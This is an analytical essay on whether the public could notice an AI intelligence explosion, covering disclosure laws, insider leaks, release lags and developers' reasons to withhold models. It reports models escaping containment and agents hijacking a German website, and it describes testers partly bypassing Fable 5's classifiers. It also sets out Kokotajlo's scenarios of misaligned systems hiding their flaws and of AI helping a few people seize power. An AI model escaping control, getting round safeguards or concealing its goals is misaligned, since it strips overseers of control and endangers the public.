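On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Alpöge worked with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People could check the proof without access to the model. By the next day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some easier statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

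Mathematics is unusually well suited to showing outsiders what a model can do, because they can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, and publishing it does the company no harm. If a model finds a better way of training AI, publishing the method would give it to competitors, and the company owns the data showing how well it works. Developers therefore have good reason to publicize their models' mathematics and say little about their models' AI research.

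Outsiders can try to infer from the proof how much the model contributes to AI research. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks that whatever made Claude so good at proofs should work for anything with a definite test, including "make AI better at making AI". Much of AI research has such a test, such as how fast a training program runs, but choosing which problem to work on doesn't, and METR's staff found models much weaker at that sort of judgement. The proof is good evidence that a model could speed up parts of AI research, but outsiders can't tell from it how much of Anthropic's research the model was doing in November.

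### How ambiguous the signs are

Even published signs can mislead. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Anthropic had publicly announced a partial result in August, but said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. The eventual proof may well have used other techniques, but hardly anyone reading the August announcement would have guessed that it was three months away.

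Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within about 40 days. It answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later decided that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

Data centres are too large to hide, but a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips inside are doing. They could be serving customers or running thousands of copies of an AI researcher. An outsider could in principle estimate how much of a company's computing power its customers use and subtract that from the total to find what is left for internal work. That requires knowing how much computing each model needs and how heavily customers use it, but companies seldom publish these figures in enough detail. Most of the chips would also be in place before an intelligence explosion began, so there might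 be no sudden building boom to notice.

Accidents can give outsiders evidence that is harder to explain away. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to reveal that it had a pre-release model "even more capable" than its GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did not name the model. But this kind of disclosure depends on the victim noticing the incident and the developer admitting its role. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to another incident, in May, when the company's agents had hijacked a German website. The public did not learn of it for more than three months.

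As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted that their models had escaped containment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such incidents, and Meta disclosed one later in the summer. Accidents also reveal only models that misbehave where others can see it, so they would not alert outsiders to a model that works as intended and makes its successor twice as good.

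### Whether insiders keep quiet

The premise that insiders would stay silent looks weakest. In November 2026, more than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their best internal models. Mills's sources described these models as far more powerful than anything for sale. Earlier that year, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over safety.

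Pride can also lead researchers to reveal a result. By Alpöge's own timeline, the proof, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years, was finished on 16 November. He had messaged Anthropic's chief executive the night before to ask about announcing it, and he published it that Friday, less than a week after it was finished and soon after the company's stock-market launch. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes him calling the timing "horrible" and adding, "I just could not live if I waited even longer".

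Leaks provide limited evidence, however. Mills's sources gave no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or something much larger. After years of exaggerated claims about AI, an employee who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun would probably need to produce documents to be believed. Sharing those documents is legally risky. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

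There may also be fewer insiders in future. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Kokotajlo expected companies to divide their staff into closed-off groups, so that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the newest systems could do. Automated research also needs fewer people. Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, both became public in 2018 after employees objected. If AI agents had done most of the work, fewer employees would have been able to object. A company can also read everything its agents write and erase their memories afterwards.

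A developer probably couldn't hide a much better model for long while hundreds of employees were using it. The developer could more easily hide how much of its research the model was doing, because few people would know the full extent and no single event would reveal it.

### Two older secrets

In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics independently discovered the technique, now called public-key cryptography, and published it from 1976 onwards. It now protects much of the traffic on the internet. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until 1997.

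This was an easy secret to keep. Few people knew it, the law required them to keep quiet, and the idea fitted on a few pages and needed no factory. But the secrecy did not preserve GCHQ's lead. Outsiders published an equivalent method within four years of Cocks's discovery, though they did not learn for another two decades that GCHQ had found it first. A new technique for training AI could stay hidden in the same way. An intelligence explosion would be harder to conceal, because even a very good technique needs a great many chips.

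The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, yet the American public did not learn its purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima. Its leaders also hid it from most of Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut its funding. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project, and Kokotajlo observes that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. The secrecy itself gave outsiders a clue, because American journals stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed this in 1942 and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme.

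An AI project's secrecy could fail in the same way, with a foreign government learning much about the project while the developer's own legislature remains uninformed. Spies and hackers have more reason to look than voters do. AI Frontiers reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design models. It also reports that an American government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

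### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. Kokotajlo expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their research and quickly build stronger ones.

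Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the new systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the White House to be included even if the company's leaders have bad intentions. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already agreed to keep it secret would treat the whistleblower as a traitor.

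Two dangers follow. Kokotajlo thinks the more likely one is that the systems end up with goals their makers did not intend, and that the small group in charge wrongly believes the systems are safe. Researchers in a hurry will make mistakes, and some could produce a system that actively hides them. The other danger is that the systems work as intended, which would give a few people control of AI that could help them take over the government. Even well-meaning people might use it to protect themselves, for instance from a trial over risks they had taken earlier.

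Kokotajlo used to think that openness was harmful because it would intensify the race to AGI. By 2025 he thought that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out about any secret American project anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep the American public and scientists uninformed.

The essay proposes that once a company's systems pass certain scores, the company should publish its best internal result on every important measure. At least ten thousand outside researchers should get monitored access to every model in internal use. The company should also publish its reasons for thinking the work is safe, and let employees criticize those reasons in public without prior approval. Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's safety claims. The essay does not ask companies to publish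 their models' weights, which terrorists could then use.

The claim about rivals is the weakest part. The comparison with Soviet spying supports it for China, but American companies probably know much less about one another than Stalin knew about Los Alamos. If the others learned that one of them had automated its research, they might move more of their chips from customers to research. Whether this outweighs the benefit of better scrutiny depends on how much faster they could go, which may not be much if they are short of chips. The argument about scrutiny is stronger, because METR's reviewers have repeatedly found problems that a developer's own staff missed or played down, and there are very few such reviewers.

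Kokotajlo also admits that secrecy might be impossible, for example if training AGI required it to learn continuously from millions of customers, and would welcome being wrong about this.

### What developers must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report on their internal use of AI, but mainly to the state. A developer must send the governor's emergency office, Cal OES, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally, according to the provision quoted on the office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A California State Assembly bill analysis defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

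| What the developer reports | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Critical safety incidents | The state, which will publish anonymized summaries from 2027 | Within 15 days |
| Transparency report on a model | Everyone | Before the model's release |

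A model that never leaves the company therefore needs no public transparency report. The law also sets no particular standard for what the public reports must contain, according to the Assembly's analysis. Its incident rules exclude anything that happens during a safety evaluation, and a state official told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

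New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues list RAISE, SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as rules that call for private reports to regulators.

The European code comes closest to having developers report whether they are using a model to build its successor. Developers that sign it agree to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". In principle, a regulator could learn from this that AI had taken over most of a company's research, but the public would find out only if the company or the regulator published the information.

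Charnock and colleagues mainly object that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what developers must disclose about internal use. A company could satisfy the European wording with a sentence like "we use the model for coding and research", which would be true of nearly every developer. They propose a list of questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. These include how the internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal AI computing goes to it. Others are whether the model usually works without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

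The questions about unsupervised work and human review are probably the most useful. A developer whose models work alone for days, with people reviewing a twentieth of the changes, is much closer to full automation than one whose staff check everything. Test scores become less informative over time, because a model that has reached the top score can't show further improvement. RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, the two tests the paper recommends, may already be too easy for the best models, according to one of its own footnotes.

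Developers have good reason to object, because disclosing the share of computing they devote to internal models would reveal their strategy to competitors, and a sudden rise could push those competitors to follow. Charnock and colleagues would publish only general summaries and send the details to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. This would protect trade secrets but leave the public dependent on officials who may lack the expertise to understand what they receive or the freedom to talk about it. In September, California's governor asked state agencies to consider wider incident reporting and auditors based inside the companies.

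### Whether reports would arrive in time

Quarterly reporting is reasonable at the present pace. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 80% between reports, a large increase but one that regulators could follow.

In the kind of software-only singularity Erdil describes, AI would make ten years of progress in six months, 20 times the current rate. A quarterly report could then be out of date by what is now about five years of progress, and an incident report filed on the fifteenth day by about ten months.

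Those figures assume a constant speed, but in an explosion most of the improvement comes at the end. In the simple model of automated research with r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the last five of ten doublings take just under three months and bring a 32-fold improvement. A developer could file one accurate report before those five doublings and another after them without missing a deadline. Under SB 53 it could also propose a longer interval between reports.

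Charnock and colleagues would partly solve this by requiring new test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. Kokotajlo's idea of publishing once systems pass a set score also ties reports to what the AI can do, so under both proposals faster progress would bring more frequent reports. But somebody has to decide what counts as a major update, and a company that improved its model a little every day might never make one. People also need time to read a report, ask questions and act on the answers.

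*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues on implementing SB 53, says that California will need to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates its own development. But California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, and anything quicker requires a two-thirds vote, an executive order or another special route. If a report in March revealed that a six-month intelligence explosion had just begun, an ordinary bill passed in response would take effect about three months after it ended.

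## Who can use a new system, and how long after its developer

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models went from internal use to selected partners and then, with some abilities blocked, to the public. Anthropic published dates for most of these steps, so this is the best case for seeing what each stage of access allows.

### What people can do at each stage

The developer's staff can do the most with a new system. They can test versions of the model saved at different points in training, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions. They can also examine the model's inner workings, train it further, connect it to the company's code, and run as many copies as the company's chips allow.

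Even internal access can widen in steps. Early in training, Mythos Preview looked capable enough that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use a model widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's computer systems. Wide internal use began on 24 February. Some systems stay internal. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on Google's private data that only Google's staff can use.

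Under vetted access, outsiders use the model on terms that the developer sets. On 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme that let selected organisations use Mythos Preview, but only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. The partners sent their requests to Anthropic's servers or a cloud provider's and never held the weights. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

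AI Frontiers had proposed something similar in August 2025, with security firms using unreleased models to repair software before attackers got public ones. People outside such a programme can benefit, because a repaired operating system is safer for everyone who runs it. But they don't learn what the model is like to work with, and they have no say in what the partners use it for.

After general release, people can try the model on their own problems, including ones the developer never thought of, but the developer can still monitor its use or withdraw it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks. It released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for the public, on 9 June. Three days later, after the US government applied export controls, Anthropic suspended the model for every user, and it restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable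 5*, 2026).

With open weights, users can also retrain the model for another purpose and train away its refusals. They no longer need the developer's permission, but they must supply their own computing power, and the largest models need many expensive chips.

### One model in two versions

Public access to a model can mean several things, even when the public and the developer's partners use the same weights. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public together with Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. They differ in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model is about to answer.

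When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch. Programs that use the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless their developers have arranged for another model to take over. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

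That percentage gives equal weight to every session, whether the user was planning a holiday or designing a vaccine. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist in June 2026 could pay for Fable 5 and seldom get its help with biology. The blocks had an even larger effect on hacking. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 at exploiting software flaws, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its requests were being sent to Opus 4.8.

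A fourth block matters more for takeoff. According to the system card, Fable's classifiers also check for work that would speed up frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic says the block is narrow and does not affect the vast majority of AI research. It says it worries that other developers might use Fable to build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's staff could therefore use Fable to build its successor, while customers could not use it to build a competing model.

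The blocks are not perfect. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for, though Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same ones. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a more general bypass after only a brief period of testing. Determined attackers can therefore probably still get the blocked abilities, though with difficulty, and the blocks also deny those abilities to honest biologists.

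Anthropic has continued to offer both versions. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

### Smaller versions and smaller amounts

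A developer can also release a smaller or faster version under nearly the same name. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, citing the risk of misuse.

In July 2025, a Google model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. About two weeks later, Google gave subscribers to its most expensive plan a faster version that performed at the bronze-medal level in Google's own tests. Google gave the gold-medal version, which could take hours on a problem, to a small group of mathematicians.

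Price and usage limits restrict access too. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Fable also used up a subscriber's allowance twice as fast. When the model returned in July, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to buy credits.

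Such limits are an annoyance for someone who wants a contract checked or a program debugged, but they matter far more for tasks that go better when thousands of copies of a model work on them together.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The largest published example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the century-old question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. They had the new model try to solve all the open ones.

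The researchers divided the agents, copies of the model that can use tools and act by themselves, into groups that worked on different versions of each problem. About 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result to build on. They shared each group's most useful ideas with the others and replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

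The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, and the whole effort about 300 billion. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million, not counting input tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

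A large company or a government could afford that, but hardly any mathematics department could. The earlier result was much cheaper. If those 100 agents wrote at about the same rate as the later ones, their output would have cost very roughly $40,000 at public prices, which a research grant might cover. But outsiders could not have bought either run, because the model, which OpenAI described as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, was not for sale.

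Outsiders with public tools also made progress. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on closely related problems, making heavy use of Claude and Codex, and had a breakthrough in mid-August. Alpöge's job makes this an imperfect example of what the public can do, but it suggests that experts with ordinary access can reach some of the same results as a developer, over months instead of days.

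Scale helps in AI research in much the same way, since a developer can run thousands of copies of a model to propose and test improvements. Even if the developer released the model on the day it was finished, almost none of its customers could afford to run that many copies, so they would still be at a disadvantage.

### How long the public has waited

The dates below come mostly from the developers' own announcements. Only Anthropic gives a date for first internal use.

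| Model | First internal use | Access for outsiders | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | Unknown, but before 14 February 2019 | Open weights on 5 November 2019 | At least eight and a half months |
| GPT-4 | Unknown; training ended in August 2022 | Paying users on 14 March 2023 | About seven months from the end of training |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Unknown; OpenAI announced the result on 19 July 2025 | OpenAI planned no release for months | Unknown |
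| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Vetted partners, announced on 7 April 2026 | No general release |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | General release on 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks, counted from the first use of Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By 1 September 2026 | None when OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September | Unknown |

The 15-week lag for Fable 5 is measured across two different models. This is fair because the lag tracks a capability, and Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The capability took six weeks to be announced and another nine to be released to the public. Anthropic had the model to itself for less than six weeks, because many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

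A model's release lag can differ from one ability to another, and it was longer for hacking. In October, more than seven months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, outsiders still had to apply for a version without the cybersecurity blocks.

The table can't establish a trend, because the lags start from different events, and GPT-2's ends with open weights while the others end with access to a server. The end of training is also a poor substitute for first internal use. OpenAI was using its Navier–Stokes model four days after it began training it, so its staff may have been using GPT-4 well before August 2022. Some of the public also got GPT-4 earlier than the table shows. Microsoft put an early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023, but confirmed this only on the day GPT-4 came out, five weeks later.

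More recent releases don't settle whether lags are getting shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model would go to a limited set of organisations first and to paying users within days, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported the same on 4 September. The vetted stage was therefore much shorter than the one for Mythos, but that doesn't show how long OpenAI had been using the model internally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that was a finished version of the Navier–Stokes model, the public waited at least 11 weeks for it. If not, the wait was longer.

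### Whether a precursor comes out in time

Suppose that a developer builds a precursor, a model impressive enough to show people what is coming, and some time later builds a transformative system. The public gets the precursor before the transformative system exists only if

release lag < interval between the precursor and the transformative system

Suppose the public gets each system three months after its developer does. If the transformative system comes 24 months after its precursor, the public has the precursor for 21 months before the developer has anything transformative. In that time, schools can change their exams and legislatures can pass laws. If the interval is two months, the developer will already have had the transformative system for a month when the precursor's release gives the public its first warning.

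These illustrative figures rest on the assumptions that the developer releases the precursor, that the public version can do whatever made the precursor a warning, and that the lag is the same in both cases. Fable 5 shows why the second assumption matters. If a model's most alarming ability is AI research, and the public version blocks some of that work, the public may have the precursor without recognising it as one.

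The third assumption could be wrong in either direction. Some of the lag comes from work that people have to do, and Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5 came out. If AI took over that work, the lag might shrink as progress sped up. But a more dangerous model needs better safeguards and longer testing, which could lengthen the lag.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that anyone has time to prepare. With a lag of three months and an interval of four, the public would have the precursor for one month, which is too short for most institutions to do anything. A slow transition also doesn't shorten the time the developer has the transformative system to itself. With a three-month lag, that time is three months whether the precursor came out two years earlier or not at all. A slow transition does change how strong everyone else's AI is during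 those months.

### How far behind a lag leaves the public

If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and the public always has what the developer had *L* months ago, then the developer has gone through *L/d* more doublings than the public. Its best system is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L/d*)

METR recently estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month lag puts the developer about 3.2 times ahead. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would put the developer 64 times ahead. The table adds METR's older doubling time of seven months and the two waits for the Mythos models.

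| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| Fifteen weeks | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 11 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |

These figures are also illustrations, and they assume a steady doubling time and a public version equal to the old internal one, with no blocks and no reduction in size. The doubling is in the length of tasks a model can handle. If the public's best model can handle tasks that take a person 27 hours, a factor of 3.2 means that the developer's best can handle tasks of about 86 hours. This does not make it 3.2 times as useful or dangerous, because the longer horizon might add little, or it might be just enough to let the model run a whole research project unaided.

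In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would keep shrinking. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, a three-month lag at the end would leave the public behind by a factor of about 32.

A six-month lag is plausible even though Fable 5 took only 15 weeks to reach the public, because a public model stays roughly the same until the next one replaces it, while the developer's internal models continue to improve. On 31 August, the day before Fable 5.1 came out, the best Anthropic model the public could use was still Fable 5. Anthropic had first reached that general level of ability on 24 February, a little over six months earlier. Customers could have gone to another developer, though, and the public's best model at any time may come from a company other than the leader.

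Under the formula, the lag also has to shrink in proportion to the doubling time to keep the public from falling further behind. To hold the factor at 1.9 while capability doubled every month, Anthropic would have had to go from first internal use to general release in about four weeks, but the step from partners to the public alone took nine weeks.

### The order of releases in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how these lags might develop at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1 to speed up its own research, and it releases Agent-1 to the public when competitors catch up with its previous model. Late that year, it releases a version that costs a tenth as much.

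In January 2027, unlike before, OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, to itself. The official reason is that the model is dangerous, but the company mainly wants it for research. Agent-3, which can program better than any person, follows in March, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. In July, the public gets Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human, and does not release it. In the happier of the scenario's two endings, the public first gets AI smarter than the best humans in May 2028, in a weaker version than the company has.

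Agent-4 arrives six months after Agent-3, and the public gets a reduced version of Agent-3 after four months. The scenario therefore meets the condition for a timely precursor, but with only two months to spare. During the four-month wait, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much as they would in sixteen months without AI, because Agent-3 makes them improve four times as fast.

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario with guessed dates, and it only partly matches what happened in 2026. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general use as too dangerous, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, but it published a long report on the model and gave about 50 partners access. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the general release nine weeks later. Customers got the full-sized model, whereas in the scenario they get a "mini" version. OpenBrain doesn't sell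 its automated researcher, while Anthropic sold its model to everyone but blocked its use for some of the work that goes into building the next one.

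## Why developers would release a system or keep it to themselves

The fictional company OpenBrain withholds its best models because it would rather use them for research. The case for a real company doing the same rests on four premises: a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to the company in-house than as a product, computing power used to serve customers can't be used for research, release helps rivals, and misuse and public anger after a release hurt the company.

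### What a model is worth inside the company

AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive staff an AI company has. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, imagine a company using AI to go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They think the income from selling access "may quickly pale in comparison". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set the company a goal of building "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The paper adds that a company could also use its best model to plan its business strategy, or to study its users' behaviour and keep them engaged for longer.

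*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working about six hours for every hour its employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Extra copies of a model add little if nobody has time to check their work, so internal use would become far more valuable once a company trusted its agents to work mostly unsupervised.

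But a model's value inside the company is not by itself a reason to withhold it. A developer can use a model for its own research and sell it at the same time, because selling software doesn't use it up. The developer would give up the income from sales only if selling the model had some drawback for the developer, so the argument depends on the other three premises.

### Chips, and what sales can buy

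Chips can't be used for research while they are serving customers. Field and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had left a leading AI company and who estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If that estimate is right, a company would do better to keep its chips for research unless customers will pay more than ten times the cost of the computing.

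This leaves out the research computing the company can buy with the income. Suppose it sells $100,000 of computing to customers for $200,000 and spends the money on new chips. It then has twice as much computing for research as it gave up, worth $2 million by the researcher's estimate. Selling is the better choice if research done after the new chips arrive is worth more than half as much as research done today. That is likely in a transition lasting many years. But if the chips take a year to arrive and the takeoff lasts six months, they come too late to help.

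A developer can also free up only a limited amount of computing power by dropping its customers. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. On that estimate, customers get less than 30%, so turning them all away would increase the computing power available for internal work by at most 43%.

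Withholding only the newest model would free up even fewer chips, since customers would keep using the older ones. A chip shortage is therefore a better reason to raise prices or limit usage than to keep a model secret.

### What rivals gain

Once a model is on sale, rivals can use it to speed up their own research or distil it into their own models. Stix and colleagues think a company might also stop sharing information about its progress so that its rivals feel less pressure to race. They expect that the first company to reach AGI will gain a lead others can't close, which would give a company little incentive to release its best systems before then.

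Part of their support for this "winner takes all" view is actually a reason to release a model. They quote the International AI Safety Report, which notes that GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. The leading company can therefore serve a huge number of customers cheaply and capture the market, but only if it releases its model. Withholding the model makes sense if the leader can instead use it to improve so quickly that nobody catches up, which depends on whether automated research keeps accelerating.

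A developer can also sell a model while limiting what rivals gain from it, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable 5's classifiers. If the classifiers worked perfectly, a rival that bought access to Fable would learn little that helped it compete. A well-funded rival could probably get around them, as testers partly did with the cybersecurity blocks, but the classifiers would still slow that rival down.

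Competition can also push a company to release its model. If a rival already sells an equally good one, a company that withholds its own loses customers and protects very little. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overestimate how likely companies are to keep models secret, because "holding a model back is expensive" and the companies want to beat one another. Anthropic's early history supports this. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became by far the better-known company. The pressure to release is strongest when several developers are nearly level, and it would mostly disappear if one of them got far ahead.

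### Safeguards, jobs and rules

Releasing a model takes a lot of work that using it internally does not, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026). The developer has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers hardly need, such as making slides and animated videos. Stix and colleagues add that developers have weaker incentives to make an internal model safe, because much of the commercial benefit of safety comes from having a product that customers trust.

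Laws can make the difference larger. California's, for example, requires a public report only for models that a developer releases. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, a policy analyst, says he expects companies to increasingly make their most important decisions before any release. Rules that apply only on release would not cover those decisions.

Patel also expects a public backlash. As far as the data show, AI has not yet taken over whole white-collar jobs, but Patel thinks it will start to within a year or two. If each new model then threatened another group of workers, a company might prefer to keep improving its AI in private. This would work only as long as the company could keep the secret. People who discovered that a company had hidden a model able to do their jobs would probably be angrier than if it had released the model.

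The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold a model, because it would apply even to a company with no interest in beating its rivals. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards don't reliably prevent it, general release is dangerous. Limiting access to vetted users avoids some of the danger and still lets the developer earn money from the model.

### Money, staff and governments

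Developers need a great deal of money. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public showed that it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The remaining $670 billion or so would have to come from customers or from investors who expected a return.

Investors don't necessarily insist on products, though. Safe Superintelligence, another AI company, announced in 2024 that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Anthropic also told investors in its filing that its core business plan was to have AI improve itself, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special class of shares, so ordinary shareholders who wanted more sales probably couldn't make the company pursue them.

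Developers that need money have a strong reason to keep selling something, but a weaker reason to sell their best model, because an older model can bring in plenty of income if no competitor offers a better one.

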